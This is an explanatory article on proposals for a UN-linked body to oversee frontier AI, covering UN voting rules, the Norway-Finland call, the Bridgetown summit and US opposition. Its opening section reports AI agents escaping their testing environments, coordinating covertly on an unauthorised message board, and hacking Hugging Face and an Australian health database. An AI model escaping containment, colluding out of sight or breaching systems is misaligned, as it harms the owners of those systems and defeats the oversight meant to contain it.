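# A United Nations AI safety council, and how coalitions of states set the agenda for international AI governance

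## What a UN AI safety council would be, and how the UN makes decisions

"UN AI safety council" means any proposed body, linked to the United Nations, that would be responsible for the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. No such body exists as of early December 2026, and the governments that come closest to wanting one do not use the name. In September 2026, a group of national leaders brought together by Norway and Finland asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

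A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today, so anyone who writes rules for frontier models has to keep deciding which models the rules cover.

### Why governments are discussing it now

Part of the reason is a series of incidents. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by themselves) built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their testing environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts open-source AI models. The UN's scientific advisers described the episode in September, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September Australia's prime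 minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

That same day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before the UN Security Council. OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for evaluation and verification systems that states could use (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Neither request requires a UN council. A treaty or a club of national testing institutes could supply common standards.

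The Center on International Cooperation noted that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. A later UN count, reported in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), found that 135 leaders mentioned AI over the whole week. Neither number measures support, since both counts would also include speeches against global AI governance.

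On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot manage this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants states to develop it within a year.

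A framework differs from a council, though, because it could be a document with no staff. Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the framework needs "credible and independent oversight", but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) does not report him naming an overseer. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September call. That seems a generous reading on the question of a new institution.

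### Standards, verification and convening

The September signatories want an institution with three functions. Setting standards means writing down what a safe product has to do, as governments did when they agreed on the crash test that a child's car seat must pass before it can be sold. Verification means having ways for one party to check that another is doing what it promised, as a food inspector does by looking in a restaurant's fridge. Convening means calling states together when an event they named in advance occurs.

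A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers an agreed response. One threshold might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and another the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. These are only illustrations, because the signatories used the term without defining it. They also did not say who would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, or what states would do once they had met.

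Their word "explore" commits nobody to founding an institution. An institution that can "enable" verification, as they put it, need not inspect anything itself. It could approve the methods and train the inspectors, while national agencies do the checking.

Verification is different from evaluation, though speakers often mention the two together. Evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it gives useful help with nerve agents. Verification checks whether someone has kept a promise. If a company has promised to disclose every model it trains above a certain size, testing the models it disclosed cannot show whether it left any out.

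### The General Assembly

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its size. Much of the drafting happens in six main committees, which all member states sit on. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, the Second with economic and financial questions, and the Fifth with the UN's budget. A committee adopts a draft and sends it to the full Assembly, which usually confirms it. Sponsors can also submit a draft directly to the full Assembly. The choice of committee can change a text considerably, because arms-control diplomats would negotiate an AI proposal in the First Committee and development diplomats would negotiate it in the Second.

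Any member state can put forward a draft resolution at any time. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, says so in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), and adds that the United States produced the UN's first AI resolution and China then produced one too.

A resolution is a text that the Assembly has adopted. For governments it is a recommendation, which they may ignore. It has more effect inside the UN, because the Assembly uses resolutions to set the budget, request reports and create new bodies. In August 2025 it created two for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A majority of states could in principle vote to create a safety council in the same way and pay for its staff. That vote would not oblige any government to admit the council's inspectors or any company to hand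 over a model.

The Assembly adopts many of its resolutions by consensus, which means only that no state asked for a vote. A government that dislikes a text may still let it through and record its reservations afterwards. Any state can request a recorded vote, and the UN then publishes how each country voted. Ordinary questions need more votes in favour than against. "Important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions are not counted. If 100 states vote yes, 40 vote no and 53 abstain, the text passes even the two-thirds test with 71 per cent of the votes cast, although just over half of the members supported it.

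Sponsors who want consensus usually have to soften the wording until the most reluctant government can accept it. A vote lets them keep the strong wording, but it also shows which governments did not support it. For AI, it matters a great deal which governments those are, because a resolution could pass 150 to 2 and still lack the support of the United States and China, the countries that lead frontier development.

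### The Security Council and the Secretary-General

The Security Council is much smaller than the General Assembly and has much more formal power. Five of its 15 members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, all member states must carry out the Council's binding decisions.

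Every Security Council decision needs nine votes in favour. Any permanent member can veto a decision by voting against it, unless the decision is procedural, such as whether to put an item on the agenda. A non-procedural draft with fourteen votes in favour therefore fails if the United States votes against it, but one with nine in favour and six abstentions passes, even if some of the abstainers are permanent members.

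This makes it much easier to get a Security Council meeting than a decision. France used its turn as Council president to convene the September session on frontier AI, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. A binding resolution would need all five permanent members to vote for it or abstain. None of the five is on the first-day list of signatories to the September call.

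The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and has no vote in either organ. He can publish reports, host summits, and bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. Beyond that, he has to persuade member states to act. Guterres's Bridgetown proposal, for example, named a goal and a deadline, but nothing follows from either unless member states take it up. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office for nearly all of the year he asked for. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) observed that major powers have increasingly bypassed the UN during his decade in office, which makes persuasion harder.

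### Four kinds of international body

People who argue about "a UN body for AI" often have quite different jobs in mind.

Some bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, study a problem but make no rules. The IPCC assesses published research and reports the findings to governments. Its counterpart for AI is the UN's Scientific Panel, which has 40 experts. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council that the panel's purpose is to give all countries the same evidence.

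Other UN bodies host talks. The yearly climate conferences, for example, give governments a place and a timetable for bargaining, and the outcome depends on the positions they bring. The Global Dialogue plays a similar role for AI, but so far it has hosted discussion, not treaty negotiations.

A body that sets standards goes further, because it tells people what to do. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopts standards for things like pilots' licences and the airworthiness of planes, and governments write them into national law. A government that departs from a standard has to notify the agency. Another UN agency writes technical standards for telecommunications. Its head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has argued that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements, Stokel-Walker reported. But no UN body is responsible for setting safety requirements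 for frontier models.

Finally, a body may inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to measure the material and compare it with what the state has declared. They can enter because the state signed an agreement allowing inspections.

One organisation can do several of these jobs. The atomic agency, for example, also publishes safety standards and hosts conferences. But the jobs make very different demands on governments. A study group needs experts and a modest budget, while inspectors need a right of entry, access to things that companies and armies prefer to keep secret, and somebody to report to when the figures do not match. The UN has one body that studies AI and another that hosts talks on it. The September signatories were asking about standards and inspection, where disagreement is more serious.

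### Agenda-setting power, and the four positions

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide, before any vote, which problems an institution takes up, how they are described, and which solutions it considers. Malta had a good deal of this power in 1967, when its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the General Assembly to take up the deep ocean floor, a subject few governments had thought about. He called the seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and proposed an international agency to manage it. Malta had been independent for three years and could not mine the seabed or stop anyone else from mining it. Fifteen years later, states included Pardo's phrase in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which also established an international seabed authority.

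In AI too, how people describe a problem affects which remedies they favour. If the problem is loss of control over frontier models, testing and inspection look like the obvious remedies, but if it is a divide between countries that have AI and countries that do not, the remedies are computing power, training and money. Both descriptions came up at Bridgetown, where participants also proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI runs on, according to Xinhua. Many governments are new to this debate. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reported. That is more than half of the UN's membership.

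Governments have taken four positions. The September signatories want states to explore a new international institution for the safety of frontier AI. The United States opposes global governance of AI altogether. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that it "totally reject[s] all efforts by international bodies" to assert such governance (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). China called for shared global governance at the September 2026 meeting (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). It wants the UN at the centre and, like many developing countries, gives priority to access to the technology and the capacity to build it. Others would begin with smaller groups of states that can agree sooner. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that his country would use its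 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of safety standards (Borenstein and Peltz). Some governments fit more than one group. Kenya and South Africa share the developing countries' interest in access, and both signed the September call.

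## The case for a new international institution

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published the leaders' call, which is about two pages long, on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI. Supporters of a new international institution think that frontier models have become dangerous, that very few companies make them, and that the rest of the world has no reliable way to check what those companies are doing.

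### What the leaders wrote

In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders begin by saying that capable AI systems have recently got round the safeguards in tests, exploited security flaws and entered real-world systems without permission. They name no company, but the description fits the July incident with OpenAI's agents. They add that leading scientists and executives fear the technology could develop faster than anyone can manage its risks.

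This diagnosis is almost entirely about control and security. The leaders do not mention jobs, disinformation or autonomous weapons, though they say that countries must develop and use AI in line with international law. They also say that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, a limited acknowledgement of governments that see this gap as the main problem.

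Their most specific demands are that companies have safety protocols visible to outsiders, test models before releasing them, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product learns much less than one who can also try a version without its safeguards and read the company's own test results.

The leaders' call for "mandatory" testing is puzzling because they address it to companies, which cannot make a test mandatory for their competitors. Only governments can do that, and the leaders' demand to governments does not include passing such a law.

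The leaders ask governments and regional organisations such as the European Union to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Airlines and their regulators have done something similar for decades, so that a fault found after a crash in one country can be fixed before it causes a crash in another. The leaders also ask governments to make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and evaluations they trust. A country like Kenya, which has no frontier developer to regulate, would probably gain more from this access than from anything else in the text.

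The last demand is that UN member states "explore" an institution while building on existing international mechanisms. Stubb went further in his own press release, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), which quotes him encouraging UN members to act so that the world would have international bodies that can set standards, follow up on verification and convene states. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

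Even the convening function has more than one reading. In the official text, the institution would call states together when an AI model's capabilities cross a threshold. A summary from the Norwegian news agency NTB, published by the broadcaster NRK, has the institution summoning states that cross the limits (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*), which suggests calling states to account rather than alerting them to a danger. The official wording takes precedence, but NTB's slip shows how much the leaders left open.

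They did not ask anyone to pause. Støre said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. This implies slowing down if control falls behind, but the three demands include no such condition. Stubb said that people could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice.

### Who signed

By the official count, 22 leaders from 20 countries signed on the first day. There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Norwegian prime minister's office released the same 22 names.

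| Region | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Denmark, Estonia, Finland (twice), Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain, and the European Commission |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore |
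| North America | Canada |

Press counts of the signatories differ. The Dutch government published the statement on 22 September, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. That count most likely includes Finland twice, since Finland has two signatures and 21 of the 22 names belong to national leaders. Another government may instead have joined overnight.

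Eleven of the 20 countries are European, and none is in Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, while heads of state or government signed for the other countries. Von der Leyen's signature carries limited weight at the UN because the Commission has no vote in the General Assembly. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on the list, so she could not speak for the other 19 on this. Stanciuc reported that the missing countries included Japan, India and the Security Council's permanent members.

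About a tenth of the UN's members signed, including some non-Western states. That is a respectable start for a demand that the UN only look into something, but it is far from a majority. None of the signatories hosts a frontier AI company, so the governments with direct legal power over the leading developers are absent.

The statement is still open for endorsement by other leaders. The Finnish president's office last changed its page on the day of publication, so its 22 names may not include leaders who endorsed the statement later. Some governments outside the group have since moved closer to it in other ways. On 12 November the UK and Norway agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI, including on security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Later that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France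 said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate "Paris Call for AI Security", allAfrica reported. Signing that document or working with Norway does not amount to endorsing a new UN-linked institution.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados was not among the first-day signatories, but two months later it co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN. Preparations seem to have been quick, as Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) reported the plan on 31 October, 23 days before the event. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to 谭's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). Before the event, Global Issues wrote that the summit was meant to close the gap between the fast-growing risks of AI and many countries'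 ability to deal with them.

That purpose shaped the summit's "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity", which, Xinhua reported, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, particularly in those countries. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. She may well have meant the Norwegian and Finnish initiative, though Xinhua does not quote her naming it.

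In September, Støre and Stubb put control of frontier models first and mentioned help for other countries in passing, whereas the Bridgetown summit was mainly about that help. Finland's transport and communications minister saw the summit as heeding the September call, but even the minister's own ministry described the main message as human-centric, well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits, according to Telecompaper. A government could support these aims without wanting a new institution.

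Guterres's position was closer to that of the September signatories. Besides the shared testing and independent oversight already described, he wants his risk management framework to include basic transparency requirements and clear safeguards. He said that there was no single model for handling AI risks and that countries should work towards comparable evaluations and common terms, 谭 reported. Without common terms, one country's institute might call a model "high risk" after testing its hacking skills while another uses the same label for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and neither could use the other's results. He also wants countries to learn from near misses as well as serious incidents, which is more than the September leaders asked for.

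It is unclear how much he wants done by his one-year deadline. allAfrica quotes him asking states only to "begin discussions", whereas Xinhua and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that he asked for the framework itself. He may have meant both, with talks starting now and a result by November 2027. But a government that wanted to do very little could point to the milder wording, since beginning a discussion is easy.

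Mottley, whose country has fewer than 300,000 people, made more concrete demands. She wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She argues that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Evidence supports her point about testing. The day before the summit, the UN's Scientific Panel published a brief on countries testing AI systems in their own languages. allAfrica reported that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that passes every test in English may therefore still give dangerous answers in Barbados, and a central institution that tested only in English would miss this.

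Testing takes computing power, which is one reason participants proposed the shared regional pools of chips. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would work together to give each country basic access. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with a similar aim.

When asked, Mottley also agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She would make the switch a condition of sale.

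Both ideas are limited because Barbados has little power over companies and servers abroad. A Barbadian court could order an American company to pay, but if the company has no assets in Barbados, someone in the United States has to enforce the order. The kill switch would work on a model that Barbados had bought, but not on an agent attacking the bank from a server abroad, which is the case she had just been asked about. To stop that agent, Barbados would need help from the company or from the government that regulates it, and it has little to offer either of them in return. Her demands probably do more to show why international rules are needed than to replace them.

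### The argument in steps

Supporters seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from the September text and the speeches around it, it goes roughly like this:

1. The risks of frontier models cross borders.
2. A government cannot properly check developers that work in another country.
3. Competing developers, and competing countries, cannot slow down alone, because a rival would overtake them.
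4. Governments therefore need a common body that can set standards and help check whether everyone is keeping to them.

Hardly anyone disputes that the risks of AI cross borders. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from November, describes frontier models as crossing borders in their development, deployment and impact. For example, an agent built by an American company broke into Australia's health database. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the break-in two days after the September call was published with his name on it. But cross-border risk on its own supports only some kind of cooperation, not necessarily a new institution. Email fraud also crosses borders, and police forces deal with it, though not very well, without a global body dedicated to it.

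The strongest argument is that no government can check foreign developers. Norway can ban the sale of a model within its borders, but it cannot send an inspector into a laboratory in San Francisco, and it may not know about a model that the company uses internally and has not released. Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, told NRK that there was no other solution when a few companies in a few countries lead the research.

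Macron thinks buyers could use their markets as leverage instead. He told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles before they get access to markets. This would give large markets real influence over products, but a rule that applies at the point of sale comes too late for a model that does damage before it is sold. The agents that caused the July incident were still in testing when they broke out.

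A better reply is that the developers' own governments could test the models and share the results. If the United States tested every American frontier model thoroughly and shared the evidence, Norway and Barbados would have much less need of a new institution. But they would have to trust Washington to be thorough with its own most valuable companies and to keep sharing the results when they were embarrassing. The leaders and aides who spoke to Zeff and colleagues see the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that is driving its economic growth, so in their view the government doing the testing would also have the most to lose from bad results.

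Goodwill may not be enough when companies compete. Suppose two companies each think that a new model needs six months of safety testing. If one tests for six months and the other for two, the faster company gets the customers and the investment. Both might prefer that everyone test for six months, but neither wants to be the only one doing it, and neither can check how long the other tests. A shared standard would define how much testing to do, and verification would let each company confirm that its rival was following it.

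Guterres said in September that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)). Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported that the heads of several of the largest AI companies had recently called for development to slow down. Støre sees the same pressure between countries. He told the Wall Street Journal that he hears the American president saying that only beating China matters.

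Supporters sometimes state this step too strongly. A company with a comfortable lead can tolerate some delay, and a government can impose tests on all the companies in its own country at once. This step alone also does not justify involving the UN. If the problem is a race between the United States and China, the obvious remedy is an agreement between those two countries, without Norway, Kenya or anyone else. The other 191 members of the UN have a reason to be involved because they cannot check foreign developers, so the case for a UN institution depends heavily on that point.

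The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from the need for common checks to a new institution, because a treaty or a network of national institutes might be enough. The Paris Declaration is awkward for anyone who wants one body in charge, because it lists international organisations, along with states and companies, among the actors that cannot manage all the risks alone. The September leaders partly allow for this by asking UN members to build on what already exists.

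Supporters' best answer is that a universal body would give every state a say. Guterres argues that only the UN has the legitimacy to lead, because the whole world is represented there. Mottley said that small states often get no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them, and a club of countries with testing institutes would not change that. Nobody knows which countries will have frontier developers in ten years, and a body open to all states from the beginning would not have to renegotiate its membership whenever frontier development moved to new countries. These are good reasons to want a universal body eventually, but it is less clear that they are reasons to start with one.

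### No powers, no budget and no date

The obvious objection to the September call is that it would not oblige anyone to do anything. The leaders did not say what powers the institution would have, who would pay for it, or when states should decide. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

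When an NRK interviewer asked Micaelsen what an appeal changes, he more or less conceded the point, then said that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had. Norway has under six million people and no frontier developer, so it cannot carry out an inspection instead, and its only alternative to an appeal may be to do nothing.

The text's vagueness probably also made the group larger and more varied, because specific inspection rights or a budget formula would have given each of the 20 governments something to object to. International institutions have started from unfinished plans before. President Dwight Eisenhower had only a sketch of what an international atomic energy agency would do when he proposed one to the General Assembly in December 1953, and the agency was established in 1957. This precedent helps Støre and Stubb less than it first appears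 to, because Eisenhower led one of the countries whose nuclear programmes were the problem, whereas they are asking for oversight of other countries' companies.

The objection still has force, because it is hard to tell what the signatories agree on. Singapore, Germany and Kenya could all agree to "explore" an institution while imagining quite different ones, and nobody would find out until they began drafting. A draft resolution from some of them, with a mandate and a budget, would therefore be a much better sign of commitment.

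### The one-year request and the next Secretary-General

Guterres did supply a date, but his successor, who takes office on 1 January 2027, is free to drop the request.

The timetable is ambitious by UN standards. Member states agreed in principle to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in September 2024, but took until August 2025 to settle the terms, even though neither body has the power to test models or set rules. Oversight of advanced models would probably take longer to negotiate because it involves trade secrets and national security, unless another serious incident makes agreement more urgent.

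The way the UN selects its Secretary-General is weak evidence about what Guterres's successor will do on AI. The Security Council recommends a candidate, whom the General Assembly then appoints, so the United States or China can veto any candidate. This may favor people who are cautious about an institution that Washington does not want, but Guterres was chosen through the same process and ended his term asking for independent oversight of the most advanced models.

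## The case against global AI governance

The United States government rejects global governance of AI in general, so it would oppose a UN institution for frontier models whatever its design. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has presented this position to the UN since 2025. President Donald Trump presented it to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day after Norway and Finland published the leaders' call.

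### What American officials have said

Kratsios rejected both "centralized control" and global governance of AI at the Security Council in September 2025, Klare reported. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that AI could not lead to a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Trump was blunter, telling the General Assembly that his country wanted no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and would encourage the technology instead of reining it in. He also promised to watch it closely, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

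The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. Unlike the flat rejections, this warning implies that dialogue is acceptable if it does not lead to global governance. The United States took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue in July, though only at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth.

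"Global governance" could mean an agency that licenses models or an office that publishes advice, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

### Would it slow AI down?

Kratsios's remark about bureaucracies is partly about delay. If a model that can help chemists find new drugs needs an official's approval, no chemist can use it until that approval is given. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made a similar point in June 2026 when he said that governments should see AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly as something to restrict (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

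An international body would probably be slower than a national one, because its members have to agree on the rules first. People outside the administration worry about this too. In discussing the Security Council's 2025 debate, the Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* says that the UN designed many of its deliberative processes in the era of telegrams.

The objection about delay applies only to a body that can make others wait. A scientific panel or an office that collects incident reports cannot hold up a release. The objection would apply fully to an agency that had to approve each model. Standards fall in between, because they have no force until a government or a customer insists on them, but after that an outdated one can last for years. A standard written for chatbots, for example, might be of little use for a swarm of agents.

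Defenders of a new body can reply that some delay is worthwhile, because a serious accident could set AI back by much more than a month of testing would. The administration itself accepts some checking before release. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. Tanner and colleagues note that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing and does not directly mention testing. Even so, if 30 days is acceptable, the disagreement is less about time than about who does the checking and whether a company can refuse.

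### Would it help rivals?

The United States has had an official policy of countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies since the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. If the General Assembly created a governance body, other governments could easily outvote the United States on its board.

American companies would also bear most of the burden. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's Scientific Panel found the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Inspectors who treated every country alike would therefore spend most of their time in America, where they might see training methods or a model's weights (the numbers a developer would least want a competitor to copy).

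At the September 2026 Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony", and China called for technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, The News International reported. An American official could reasonably take this as a sign of how Beijing would use a seat on the board.

The worry about capture, unlike the worry about delay, applies to some bodies with no binding powers. A company that helps to write a technical standard can steer it towards its own products, and every government that copies the standard spreads that advantage. There is much less to gain from influencing a panel that summarises published research, although governments could still fight over its wording.

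Careful design would deal with part of the problem. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection agreements, a state can refuse a particular inspector. An AI body could go further by leaving the testing of American models to American agencies and checking only the agencies' methods. This would protect secrets, but Norway and Barbados would again have to trust the US government's results.

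If the United States does not take part, China has more say over the standards, and American companies that sell abroad may have to meet them anyway.

The heads of two leading American companies asked the Security Council for more international cooperation than their government wants. Xinhua reported that, besides the common standards and verification already described, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These requests make it harder to defend the American position simply as protecting the companies. They do not show that such rules would be good for everyone, since large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

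### Would it know what it was doing?

"Bureaucracies" also suggests officials who do not understand what they are regulating. Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, sets out the evidence for this better in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay in the Yale Journal of International Affairs. He points out that a handful of countries and their companies have most of the cutting-edge expertise.

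Every international body would face this shortage of expertise. It matters far more for a body that tests models than for one that only calls meetings, because the people who can find a hidden flaw in a frontier model can earn far more at the company that built it. Nabil concludes only that the UN should invest in expertise and work closely with companies and universities.

Most national governments also struggle to recruit frontier evaluators, which gives small states a reason to support a shared international team. Barbados is unlikely to recruit a full team of its own, so a shared team would be useful to it even if that team were weaker than OpenAI's. A weak international team would add much less for the United States, which has its own evaluators.

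### The worry about drift

In September 2025 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, replied to Kratsios that it was "a misrepresentation" to say the UN was getting into AI regulation. He said that regulation stays with sovereign jurisdictions, while the UN provides platforms for cooperation (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). He was right about the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, since neither can regulate anyone.

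Discussion of AI governance in 2025 was followed by demands for rules, which undermines the reassurance that it would remain only discussion. Within about a year, Guterres was asking for independent oversight of advanced models, and the leaders of 20 countries wanted the UN to explore an institution that sets standards.

Climate policy followed a similar path. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess research, and by 1992 they had negotiated a climate treaty. But the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emissions targets under that treaty, so its target was never binding. Drift can pressure and embarrass a government, but a treaty can't bind that government without its consent. The Security Council can bind countries that object, but the United States has a veto there. Kratsios therefore has good reason to expect more pressure, but much less reason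 to fear that the UN will impose rules on his country.

### The White House accord

Washington's domestic alternative is a voluntary agreement with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits. "Morally binding" means that no law enforces the commitment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

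The signatories gave no dates in September. They have since agreed some with the administration's AI task force, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
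| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put basic company standards for these controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The auditors do not have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the deadline by hiring one on 31 December and receive the first report after it has released several more models.

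This is still closer to the September leaders' call than the speeches suggest, because an external auditor might get the access that Støre and Stubb wanted for independent evaluators. But each company hires its own auditor and adopts its own internal standards, so a company with undemanding standards could pass easily. Companies also hire their financial auditors, but the law usually requires those audits and the accountants follow common rules.

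None of the five deadlines guarantees foreign governments anything. If an auditor found in February that a model could break into hospital networks, Norway would hear about it only if the company or the US government chose to disclose it.

The accord does move faster than the UN. Its first deadline falls three months after the signing, whereas UN members needed eleven months to settle the terms of a panel and a dialogue. It also applies directly to several of the companies that the September signatories are worried about and cannot regulate. The White House is considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A law could make them enforceable, but other countries would still depend on American officials to enforce it.

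### The US–China channel

Abroad, Washington works through groups that it leads, such as Pax Silica, which is meant to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. At its June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica at that summit, Tanner and colleagues report, and three months later their leaders signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, evidently seeing no contradiction. Gold (2026) describes the administration as isolated in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, which therefore seems fair for safety but not for AI policy as a whole.

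The United States has also made a narrow arrangement with China, its main rival. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, and China confirmed it the next day. The two governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, though the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

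The US-China agreement to discuss AI is a political understanding, not a treaty. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that Trump and Xi reached no binding agreement on AI. Even on military crisis communications, the two sides planned to sign only a memorandum, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

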